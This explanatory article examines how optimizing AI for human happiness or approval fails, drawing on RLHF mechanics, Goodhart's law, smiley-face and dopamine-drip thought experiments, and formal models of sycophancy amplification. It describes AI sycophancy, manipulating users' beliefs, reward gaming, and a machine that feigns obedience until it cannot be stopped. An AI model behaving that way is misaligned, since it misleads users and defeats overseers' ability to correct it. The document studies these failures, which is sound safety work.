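# Failure modes of making human happiness or expressed approval the objective

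## What it means to make happiness or approval the objective

An AI system that learns by optimization is trained to increase a quantity called its objective. That quantity could be human happiness or people's approval of what the system does. Classical utilitarians made happiness the aim of social choice. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard brought the idea to AI early on when he suggested rewarding machines for pictures of smiling faces, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Happiness maximizer*. Approval has been used more in practice. Developers of chat assistants collect human judgments about which answers are better, then train models to produce more of the kind people prefer.

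Critics argue that strongly optimizing for happiness or approval leads to manipulation, flattery or hollow contentment. Defenders reply that any other target replaces the user's idea of the good with someone else's. Much of the argument depends on what "happy" and "approve" mean, because each word covers several measurable quantities, and the same behavior can rank differently on each.

### Five readings of the objective

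Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she was out of line in a quarrel with her brother. He returned her car three hours late, and she told him in front of his children that he had always been selfish. The assistant could affirm her by saying that her anger made sense and she was right to stand up for herself. Or it could challenge her by saying that the lateness was annoying, but her remark probably hurt him and she might call him tomorrow.

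One option for a developer is to score felt pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes hedonists about happiness as identifying it with the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. The affirming answer almost certainly scores higher for the rest of the evening. Over a year the ranking could reverse if the quarrel hardens and the woman loses touch with her brother, so the developer must also choose a period over which to add up the feelings.

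Reported life satisfaction is a person's judgment of their life as a whole, which researchers collect with questionnaires. A single conversation would barely change it, so the two answers would score about the same unless the woman happened to fill in the survey after a reconciliation or an estrangement. Some research also suggests that people form these judgments on the spot and that trivial things such as the weather sway them, though psychologists still dispute how much this matters.

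Expressed approval is a favorable signal about an answer, such as a high rating, a thumbs-up, or a choice of that answer over another. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people talked with a model about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had altered the model either to affirm the user or not to. People who talked to the affirming model rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. They were also more certain that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to take steps to repair the relationship.

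Developers can also infer approval from engagement, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. The affirming answer would probably score higher on this measure too, since participants in the same experiment said they were more likely to come back to the affirming model, although they were stating an intention and this was not a record of actual visits. Engagement is also ambiguous, since the woman might return because the advice was good or because the quarrel got worse.

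Considered approval is the approval a person would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. The woman would probably prefer the challenging answer if she found out that her niece had cried all the way home, but she might not if she found out that her brother had kept the car out of spite. The gap between immediate and considered approval also appears in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the assistant Claude, found users who had sent messages the AI drafted for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A system can't observe considered approval directly, so a system that targets it has to estimate it.

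### How a human signal becomes a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to shape a model's behavior using human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a system that follows instructions.

It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no tendency to help. Given the woman's message, such a model might continue it as if completing a forum post. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses, and trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

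Then the contractors compared outputs. For each of some 33,000 prompts they ranked several answers from best to worst, and a ranking breaks down into pairwise choices. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that assigns any answer a single number. In the usual formulation, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the difference between two rewards fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

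P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model gives the affirming answer a reward of 1.2 and the challenging answer 0.4, it predicts that people will choose the affirming one about 69% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards so that the model assigns high probability to the choices people actually made.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Formally, the algorithm searches for the policy (the system's rule for choosing outputs) with the highest expected reward. Developers commonly add a penalty if the policy drifts too far from the starting model.

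During reinforcement learning, nobody needs to look at the answers, because the reward model stands in for the people who made the comparisons. Those people are not the user. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. In the quarrel case, the approval that shapes the answer comes from a contractor with no stake in the family.

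Current training pipelines also use signals other than approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company considers, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published behavior guidelines, and whether users like them. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often generate training data from written principles too, though human feedback remains central. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish a constitution, which sets general principles, from a rubric, which turns them into criteria for a particular prompt. An automated judge can then mark each criterion pass or fail, and *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the fraction passed as the reward.

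A rubric for the quarrel might require that the answer acknowledge the woman's anger, consider the brother's side, avoid inventing facts about him and suggest a next step. The affirming answer would meet two of the four criteria and score 0.5, while the challenging answer would meet all four and score 1. Written criteria can therefore reverse the ranking that raw approval would produce, but whoever writes them decides what counts as a good answer.

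### Why anyone would choose these objectives

The moral case for making life satisfaction or approval the objective is that it defers to the people affected. Life satisfaction appeals to many philosophers because it fits an ideal of individual sovereignty, on which each person decides how well their own life is going. Approval applies the same principle to smaller matters, such as whether an answer was useful. The defense of felt pleasure is different. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives the hedonist's argument that it is strange to think something I never experience could make my life go better or worse. Even people who want a richer objective worry about imposing one. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, proposes aiming AI at human flourishing but rejects paternalistic definitions of the good life.

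Happiness and approval are attractive objectives in practice because they are easy to measure. Simple self-reports of happiness correlate with friends' reports, smiling, health and longevity. They may be poor guides to one person's absolute level of happiness but still good enough to compare large groups, just as many inaccurate thermometers could show that Minnesota is colder than Florida. Ratings of an assistant's answers are even easier to collect.

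Approval training worked. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That result is a little circular, since the model was trained on the same kind of judgment used to evaluate it. The gains in accuracy are stronger evidence. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want assistants that serve long-term well-being, but they still think immediate preference is a reasonable objective for summarizing, coding and retrieval. Their complaint concerns personal advice, and they ask for an optional mode rather than a change to the default.

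### Goodhart's law

The general worry about such targets predates AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* traces this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In AI the measure is a proxy, a quantity that developers can record and use in place of what they care about.

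Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can fail to track its goal. In the regressional form, selecting for high scores also selects for noise, so the top-rated answers include some that scored well only because the rater was generous. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. For example, a little warmth may go with good advice, but the pattern does not extend to extreme warmth. In the causal form, an intervention raises the score without advancing the goal, as when an assistant ends each message with a plea for a thumbs-up. The adversarial form requires a second party with its own aims, such as a contractor who games the ratings for a bonus.

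Optimizing a proxy does not always do harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error and examines what happens to the goal as one selects for ever higher proxy scores. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the goal's variance is three times the error's, each extra unit of proxy raises the goal by about three-quarters of a unit, even though the correlation between the two fades among the top scores. The paper calls this case benign. In another case, extreme errors are far more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal. Pushing the proxy up then drives the goal toward its minimum.

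*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with real users at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users would react to a reply with a heart emoji, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a small weight on hearts, the rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With three times the weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The model trained with the higher weight also said goodbye more often, since users often leave a heart as they sign off. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn in conversations that nobody was trying to end. The size of the helpfulness loss is uncertain because that score comes from a reward model, but the farewells can be seen directly in the replies.

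### Manipulation, sycophancy and degenerate satisfaction

Manipulation here means raising a person's approval by changing their beliefs, feelings or preferences in ways they would reject if they understood them. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead that person to believe the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. If the false belief makes the person happier with the advice, the assistant has raised approval through manipulation. The definition doesn't require intent, since training can favor a misleading account just because people rate it well.

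Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the facts or good judgment call for something else. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found that approval data can favor it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which OpenAI judged to be one of several likely contributors to the sycophancy.

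Cheng and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for unwarranted affirmation of a person's actions or self-image, as opposed to agreement with a factual claim. An assistant can flatter a user while contradicting them, for example by telling a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them.

Degenerate satisfaction is a state that scores high on happiness or satisfaction but lacks what made happiness seem worth pursuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a country whose citizens report high life satisfaction only because they would settle for anything short of agony. People in a second country could be less satisfied but better off by their own values, because they expect more. A system that maximizes satisfaction scores could therefore raise them by lowering people's expectations. It could make the woman sincerely feel that she never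 needed a brother. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has shrunk to fit what a person can get.

### Wrong measure or wrong goal

Critics of making happiness or approval the objective often conflate two complaints. One is that the measure doesn't capture what it is meant to. Heart reactions at Meta rewarded farewells, and a thumbs-up given in anger may not reflect what the woman thinks a week later. Someone who makes this complaint can still accept happiness or approval as the goal and ask for better surveys, delayed ratings or better-informed raters.

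The other objection would hold even if happiness could be measured perfectly. The encyclopedia's example is Ned, a happy man whose wife and friends secretly hate him. Most people who learned the secret would still think Ned had been happy, but they would no longer think his life was going well. Aristotelians have the same doubt about a contented couch potato, because they hold that a good life consists in exercising human capacities. A more accurate measure of happiness would resolve neither case and would only let a system pursue the wrong thing more efficiently.

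Approval has a similar problem. Even when the woman's approval is fully informed, it doesn't include her brother's, though the advice affects him as much as her. Anderson and colleagues make the general point that training for the current user's satisfaction leaves effects on other people mostly invisible.

The two complaints need different evidence. Experiments on ratings can show that a measure has diverged from what people feel or would endorse, but they cannot settle whether Ned's life is going well. A convinced hedonist will say that it is, as long as the secret is kept and the hatred never affects how he feels.

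## Thought experiments about maximizing happiness

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a short column in a computer graphics journal, proposed the plan debated in most of the AI literature on happiness. Hibbard distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes in them. He proposed giving machines a motive instead. Developers would train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the recognizer into more intelligent machines as a fixed source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and count those predictions in the reward.

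Hibbard himself noticed that average happiness can rise when an unhappy person dies. If three people rate their happiness at 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, but it rises to 8.5 if the third person dies. He therefore warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where they need it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the plan as an example of technical failure in a book chapter he circulated in 2006. He asked whether a network that had learned to separate smiling faces from frowning ones would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a powerful enough machine could earn more reward by filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces than by pleasing people.

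Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) explains why he thought this could happen. Developers might label three photographs of smiles as positive and a set of frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. The rule "a smiling human being" fits all the labels, but so does "anything shaped like a smile", so which rule the machine learns depends on how its learning algorithm generalizes. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story, possibly a legend, about an army project to train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. The network classified 100 new test photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

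Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) argues that the scenario contradicts itself, because Yudkowsky assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from putting them in different categories. Anyone can distinguish the Mona Lisa from a living woman and still say that both are smiling. Similarly, a superintelligence could see every difference between a molecular smiley and a person, and its reward could still count both.

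In a later message to the same mailing list, Hibbard (2006) replied that people agree almost unanimously about what a human being is, and that a machine rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn to do the same. He also withdrew the part of the 2001 plan that fixed the recognizer in advance, and now wanted machines to keep learning from people what happiness looks like. This is a decent answer to the smiley faces, but a much weaker one to another case in *Magical Categories*, in which the machine's concept of a human smile is perfect. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles, which it would correctly classify as human smiles.

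Hibbard eventually accepted a version of this point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which concedes that the 2001 proposal could lead machines to alter people so that they express more happiness. The book proposes that machines rate possible futures by the values people hold today. Suppose a machine could give everyone a drug tomorrow that makes them rate any life as 1, the top of the scale. If the machine scores that future by asking the drugged people, it gets a 1. Hibbard would instead have it consult a model of the same people as they are today, let them explore a simulation of the drugged future, and use their rating, which might be 0.1. The machine then gains nothing by changing people to make them easier to please. But Hibbard also thought it would be a catastrophe if machines served our old values forever, so the machine has to relearn people's values from time to time.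 By then its own actions may have altered those values as a side effect, and dealing with this needs a formal model of changing preferences.

### Knowing what people meant

The most natural objection to all of these stories is still Hibbard's claim that a capable machine would not be fooled, because it would know what its makers had in mind. Yudkowsky (2006) replied on the mailing list that this treats the machine as a reader who receives its code, looks it over and hands it back if it seems wrong. In his view there is no such reader, because the machine is the code.

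Suppose a machine chooses whichever plan it predicts will produce the most smiles. Telling jokes would produce five billion smiles and delight the programmers, while freezing everyone's facial muscles into a smile would produce eight billion and horrify them. The machine may accurately predict the horror, and may even infer that "smiles" was a clumsy stand-in for a good life, but its rule still favors the second plan because it counts only smiles. The programmers' horror would affect the choice only if it changed the number of smiles, for example by leading them to switch the machine off.

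Yudkowsky later added a preface to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying he had never thought a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand. He thought the difficulty was getting a machine to value them. The distinction is easier to see with current language models, which can explain why a paralyzed smile is not happiness, but we can't tell from that ability alone what guides their behavior.

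*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), by Richard Loosemore, a mathematician and AI researcher at Wells College, takes its title from a scenario in which a computer told to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore thought such a machine would be incoherent. Any superintelligence, Loosemore argued, would know that its concepts are vague, that its probability estimates contain errors and that limited resources cut its reasoning short. If its programmers told it that the drip was exactly the kind of mistake these weaknesses produce, the scenario could continue only if the machine replied that it didn't care. It would then be treating its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions are fallible. Loosemore called the assumption that its conclusions are beyond question the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and predicted that a machine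 built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

He also blamed the scenarios on a picture of AI as a logical engine pursuing an explicitly written goal. He thought human minds work by settling many weak constraints at once, so that no single statement controls everything they do. He observed that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas there were about seven billion human minds.

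*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the machine in the story would go ahead however humble it was about its beliefs. It listens to the protests and concludes that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake and that people will be miserable for a few seconds before the drip takes effect. Neither belief gives it a reason to stop, because its goal is to make people happy and the drip does that.

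Loosemore replied in the same discussion that clinging to the literal goal against all this evidence was exactly what he meant by the doctrine. Whether people's protests are relevant depends on how the machine represents its goal. Another participant imagined a machine built to make human brain chemistry match a recorded sample as closely as possible. Protests about true happiness have no bearing on that task, so a machine can pursue a precisely defined quantity without contradiction even if everyone else regards that goal as a mistake. If the goal is to do whatever the programmers say will make people happy, their protests are directly relevant, although the machine could still influence what they say.

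Loosemore made a better argument later in the thread. He agreed that some planning mechanisms would produce the bizarre behavior, but thought a machine that dumb would blunder throughout its development and never learn enough to outwit anyone. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), by contrast, Yudkowsky describes a machine that at first makes people smile, so its makers believe their method works, and goes wrong only once it can manufacture smiley faces. Whether bad goals lead to visible failures early is an empirical question, and neither man had a trained system to test it on.

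### Perverse instantiation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases like these, where a machine satisfies the stated goal in a way its programmers never intended. John Danaher goes through the main cases in a 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A superintelligence told to make people smile paralyzes their faces into beaming grins. If the programmers rule out direct interference with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centers. Bostrom expected the machine to understand that its programmers didn't mean this, but wrote that it "will care about what we meant only instrumentally". It might study their intentions mainly to look obedient until they could no longer stop it.

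In *Superintelligence 12*, an online discussion of the book, a reader objected that understanding a goal takes the same skill as understanding its limits, so a machine that can grasp "make ten paperclips" can also grasp "without killing people or disturbing the world". This is a fair point about systems that follow instructions in ordinary language. It applies less when the goal is a learned score, because nobody has written down the exclusions and the training examples may not have covered them.

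A frozen smile doesn't show how a person feels, so it fails as a measure of happiness, but a person with the electrodes may feel wonderful. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, make the case as precise as they can by defining pleasure through neuroscience. They cite an account in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine could apply the maximum gloss to everything people sense, or restructure their brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt perfect. It is hard to say what is wrong with either outcome if pleasure is all that matters.

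### The experience machine

Robert Nozick asked much the same question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), without involving AI. He imagined neuroscientists offering you a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You could feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would believe it was really happening. He stipulated that other people could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay behind to look after others.

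His target was the view that a person's wellbeing depends only on their mental states. The argument against it runs roughly as follows:

1. If only experiences mattered to how well a life goes, a life in the machine would be better than an ordinary life with less pleasant experiences.
2. Most people judge that it would not be better, and would refuse to plug in.
3. The best explanation of this judgment is that things other than experience matter to how well a life goes.
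4. So experiences are not all that matters.

Nozick's own explanation was that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experience of doing so. A man in the tank may feel brave or generous but has never done anything for anyone. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", a phrase quoted in the New Statesman (2025).

The argument also applies to life satisfaction and expressed approval. Someone in the tank could sincerely report complete satisfaction with life and would give the machine the highest rating it offered. Considered approval, meaning what a person would approve of after learning the relevant facts, might avoid this problem because those facts include being in the tank.

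### Learning to want less

The experience machine changes only what people perceive, but a system could also change their standards. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called the fox's preference adaptive because it formed without the fox's awareness and only in response to the grapes being out of reach. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want different things.

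Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum found the same pattern in human poverty. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discussed a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but hardly any widows did, although widows were especially deprived. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes undernourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and seemed not to be angry about it. After a government program taught them about their situation, they became much more discontented and began to demand water, electricity and health visits.

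A system rewarded for the women's satisfaction would have had a reason to keep that program away from them. Life satisfaction is especially vulnerable to lowered expectations. If a woman's circumstances rate 5 and she expects 8, a system can close the gap by improving her circumstances or by persuading her to expect 5. Approval has the same weakness, since a user who has stopped hoping for a good answer may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre one. Even full information may not help, because a woman whose wants have shrunk can know every fact about her village and still approve of it.

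Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why a powerful machine told to satisfy human desires might rewrite them instead. A person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no possible world would satisfy them all. Different people's preferences also conflict; for example, two people can't both win the same contest. The machine could remove both problems by making everyone want only to lie on the ground.

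Not all adaptation is a loss, though. A violinist who injures a hand and comes to love teaching has adjusted to what is possible, and few people would call that contentment fake. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that nondisabled people are too quick to dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as mere adaptation. A theory that discounts some people's satisfaction therefore needs a criterion for deciding whose to discount.

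### Sumner's condition

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner identified wellbeing with authentic happiness, by which he meant satisfaction with one's life that is both informed and autonomous. The first requirement deals with deception. If a woman is happy in her marriage but her husband is secretly unfaithful, whether her happiness counts depends on whether learning of the infidelity would change how she feels about her life. People would react differently, and Sumner let each person's own response decide. The autonomy requirement deals with the widows and the fox by excluding satisfaction that rests on values instilled by manipulation or an oppressive upbringing.

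This leaves the judgment to the subject while ruling out the worst cases. It would exclude the assistant that makes a woman sincerely feel that she never needed her brother, which a test of information alone might allow. But it is much harder to turn into an objective, because a developer would have to estimate how people would feel if they knew more and set a standard for which influences undermine autonomy. Parents, friends and advertisements all shape what people want, and so will an assistant that someone consults every day.

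### Hedonist replies and the survey evidence

Hedonists can accept that people recoil from the experience machine and deny that this is strong evidence about wellbeing. Roger Crisp, in *Reasons and the Good* (2006), suggests that evolution may explain why we value accomplishment for its own sake, since groups that admired it would have done better. According to an old observation, people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. A hedonist would therefore expect happy people to care about honesty and achievement for their own sake, and to hate the idea of giving them up. On this view, we would refuse the machine even if hedonism were true, which undermines the third premise of Nozick's argument.

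Other philosophers suspect that people reject the machine because of how the example is set up. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* collects several of these suspicions, including some from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. People may not believe the machine will work as promised. They may be unable to set aside their duty to the people they love, however firmly they are instructed to. The tank and electrodes may disgust them. Or they may show status quo bias, a tendency to prefer what they already have.

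Felipe De Brigard tested the last idea by reversing the story in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He told students that they had been living in an experience machine and asked whether they wanted to return to reality. About 24 students received each version of the question. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when it was life in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that refusing Nozick's offer is no evidence that people value contact with reality.

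The samples are tiny. With 24 students, 54% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. In the Monaco version, someone who values reality should leave, and so should someone who values only pleasure if Monaco is more fun, yet half the students stayed. That suggests a strong preference for the life one already has, though it needn't be a bias. A student who stays may be thinking of a sister or a boyfriend, and Basil Smith raised this kind of worry about the study in 2011.

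*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, by Dan Weijers, argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. In Weijers's later surveys, 16% of 79 people chose the machine in Nozick's original story. Weijers tried to remove several distortions at once with a version about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his best experiences in the machine. About 55% of 82 people said Boris should choose the machine for his own sake. Intermediate versions suggested that choosing for a stranger and splitting the past evenly between machine and reality each added about 12 percentage points to the share choosing the machine.

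In a survey that they began in 2016 and published in 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared Nozick's experience machine with an "experience pill", which has similar effects but leaves the user in the world, and with a pill that improves a person's abilities. People accepted the experience pill more readily than the machine, and the ability pill most readily of all. Hindriks told the BBC's *Experience machines* (2024) that Nozick had been "sharing his own intuition" about what most people would do. The surveys support Nozick in that most people refuse the original offer, but their refusal depends heavily on details that shouldn't matter if they were only weighing pleasure against reality.

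Some philosophers reply that trained judgment should count for more than students' first reactions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the expertise objection. Eden Lin offers a better defense in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016), replacing the choice with a comparison of two lives that feel exactly alike from the inside, one lived in reality and the other in a machine. Nobody has to switch lives, so there is no status quo to prefer, and the machine can't malfunction because the experiences are stipulated to be the same. Many people still think the real life goes better. Hedonists have to explain that judgment away as a habit formed in ordinary life, where discovering a deception usually hurts.

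The 55% who chose the machine for Boris were judging what would be best for one man who had a choice. They were not endorsing a superintelligence that puts everyone in a machine. A hedonist can think life in the machine is better and still object to forcing people into it, if only because whoever runs the machine might be wrong about what those people will feel.

### From a bad goal to a trained system

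A thought experiment can refute a general claim with one convincing counterexample. If a life in the tank, or a village that has learned not to ask for water, scores perfectly and still lacks something important, then a higher score is not always an improvement. We can be as confident in this conclusion as we are in our judgment about the case, whether or not anyone could build the tank.

These thought experiments don't establish how likely a real system is to pursue such a goal. The dopamine drip would happen only if training produced a system that chooses actions by how much happiness they create, applies its idea of happiness to situations far outside its training, and can alter people more easily than it can help them. Its makers would also have to fail to notice or stop it. Danaher, who takes Bostrom's cases seriously, admits that it is hard to know what standard of possibility to apply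 to them. Muehlhauser and Helm say they have in mind a future machine whose goals assign values to states of the world, not the reinforcement-learning agents of their day.

Chat assistants only partly fit these thought experiments. Training against a reward model could produce a system that tries to help, one that tries to look helpful, or one with a bundle of habits and no overall aim, and all three might earn similar scores. Yudkowsky's point about the photographs of smiles applies here too, because the training signal guarantees neither the goal the developers wanted nor the literal goal of maximizing approval.

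## Mathematical models of optimizing approval

With a mathematical model, researchers can assume a rule for how people give approval and calculate which behavior would earn the most, without knowing what a trained system is trying to achieve. If that behavior is bad for people, better training will not fix the problem, because it brings the system closer to that behavior.

The models differ in what is wrong with the evaluator, the person whose reactions supply the approval. In some models, the evaluator is biased and prefers an agreeable falsehood to an accurate correction. In others, the evaluator is uninformed, wanting the right thing but seeing only part of what the system did. In still others, the evaluator judges sensibly at first, but the system then changes what that person wants. Each result shows that optimizing approval goes wrong under certain conditions, but we can't determine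 from the mathematics alone how often those conditions hold.

### Biased evaluators

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes. An assistant can agree or correct them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes agreement more common. They begin with the usual goal of the reinforcement-learning stage, which is to raise reward without drifting too far from the starting model:

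maximize E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

In this formula, x is the user's prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives that answer. E is the average over the answers that the policy π produces, and π_base is the policy before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. β sets the optimization pressure. A larger β reduces the penalty for differing from π_base, so the policy can change more to increase its reward.

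For any prompt, exactly one policy maximizes this expression:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

One model of optimizing approval multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly reward affects the result, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. This makes high-reward answers more likely and the rest less likely.

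Suppose the original model agrees with the false claim about muscle 40% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and β is 2. Optimizing for reward then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. The probability of agreement rises to 0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or about 64%, so a modest difference in reward is enough to make a model that usually corrected the user usually agree.

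The general result is a theorem about covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let g be any feature of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Then training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z(x)

with the covariance taken over the original model's answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when the answers that agree tend to have larger values of exp(βr). If the optimization pressure is weak, this simplifies to a comparison of averages, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition. Agreement goes up if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. The increase is then roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the gap in average reward, where p is the original rate of agreement. For the muscle question that comes to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 percentage points, almost the same as the exact figure.

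The factor p × (1 − p) explains why a model whose answer is already nearly certain barely changes. If the original model agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward gap and the same β raise agreement to just 2.7%, because there are too few agreeing answers for the reward to promote. This protection holds only under moderate pressure. With β at 10, agreement would rise from 1% to about 60%, because the extra factor grows to almost 150.

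Strong pressure can also reverse the direction of the change, since exp(βr) gives enormous weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, a brilliant one, earns 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, so at β = 0.1 its share rises from 40% to 41%. At β = 1, the brilliant corrections get so much weight that agreement falls to about 10%. If the rare high-reward answers were flattering instead, strong pressure would favor flattery even when corrections earned more on average.

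The same logic applies to best-of-N selection, which leaves the model unchanged, draws N answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. If agreeing answers always outscore corrections and 40% of the model's answers agree, the user will see an agreeing answer 87% of the time when N is 4, because a correction is shown only if all four draws are corrections.

### How rater bias becomes a reward gap

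In this model, the reward gap comes from the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that raters choose one answer over the other, so a gap of 0.5 means raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. A preference this mild, which a developer could easily overlook when reading through the comparisons, is enough to produce the jump from 40% to 64%.

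Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than corrections exactly when raters' log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer, averaged over comparisons between the two, are positive. Agreement can win most of these comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins once in 10,000. Agreement wins 63% of comparisons overall, but the tenth answer's log-odds are negative enough to pull the average below zero, so agreeing answers receive a lower average reward than corrections.

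The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, and raters whose choices follow the formula. If their choices don't follow it, the learned reward can lean the opposite way from the raters. The paper constructs a case with four possible answers in which raters' log-odds lean toward agreement but the learned reward leans slightly toward correction. A second theorem shows that the two lean the same way if the raters' bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

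Raters might favor agreement because it feels supportive, even when they know the user's claim is false, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions are the bigger problem when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button. They haven't tested this, but having strangers rate the same answers would be an easy way to check. There is more evidence for the bias itself, since studies of preference datasets have found that raters favor answers that match the user's beliefs.

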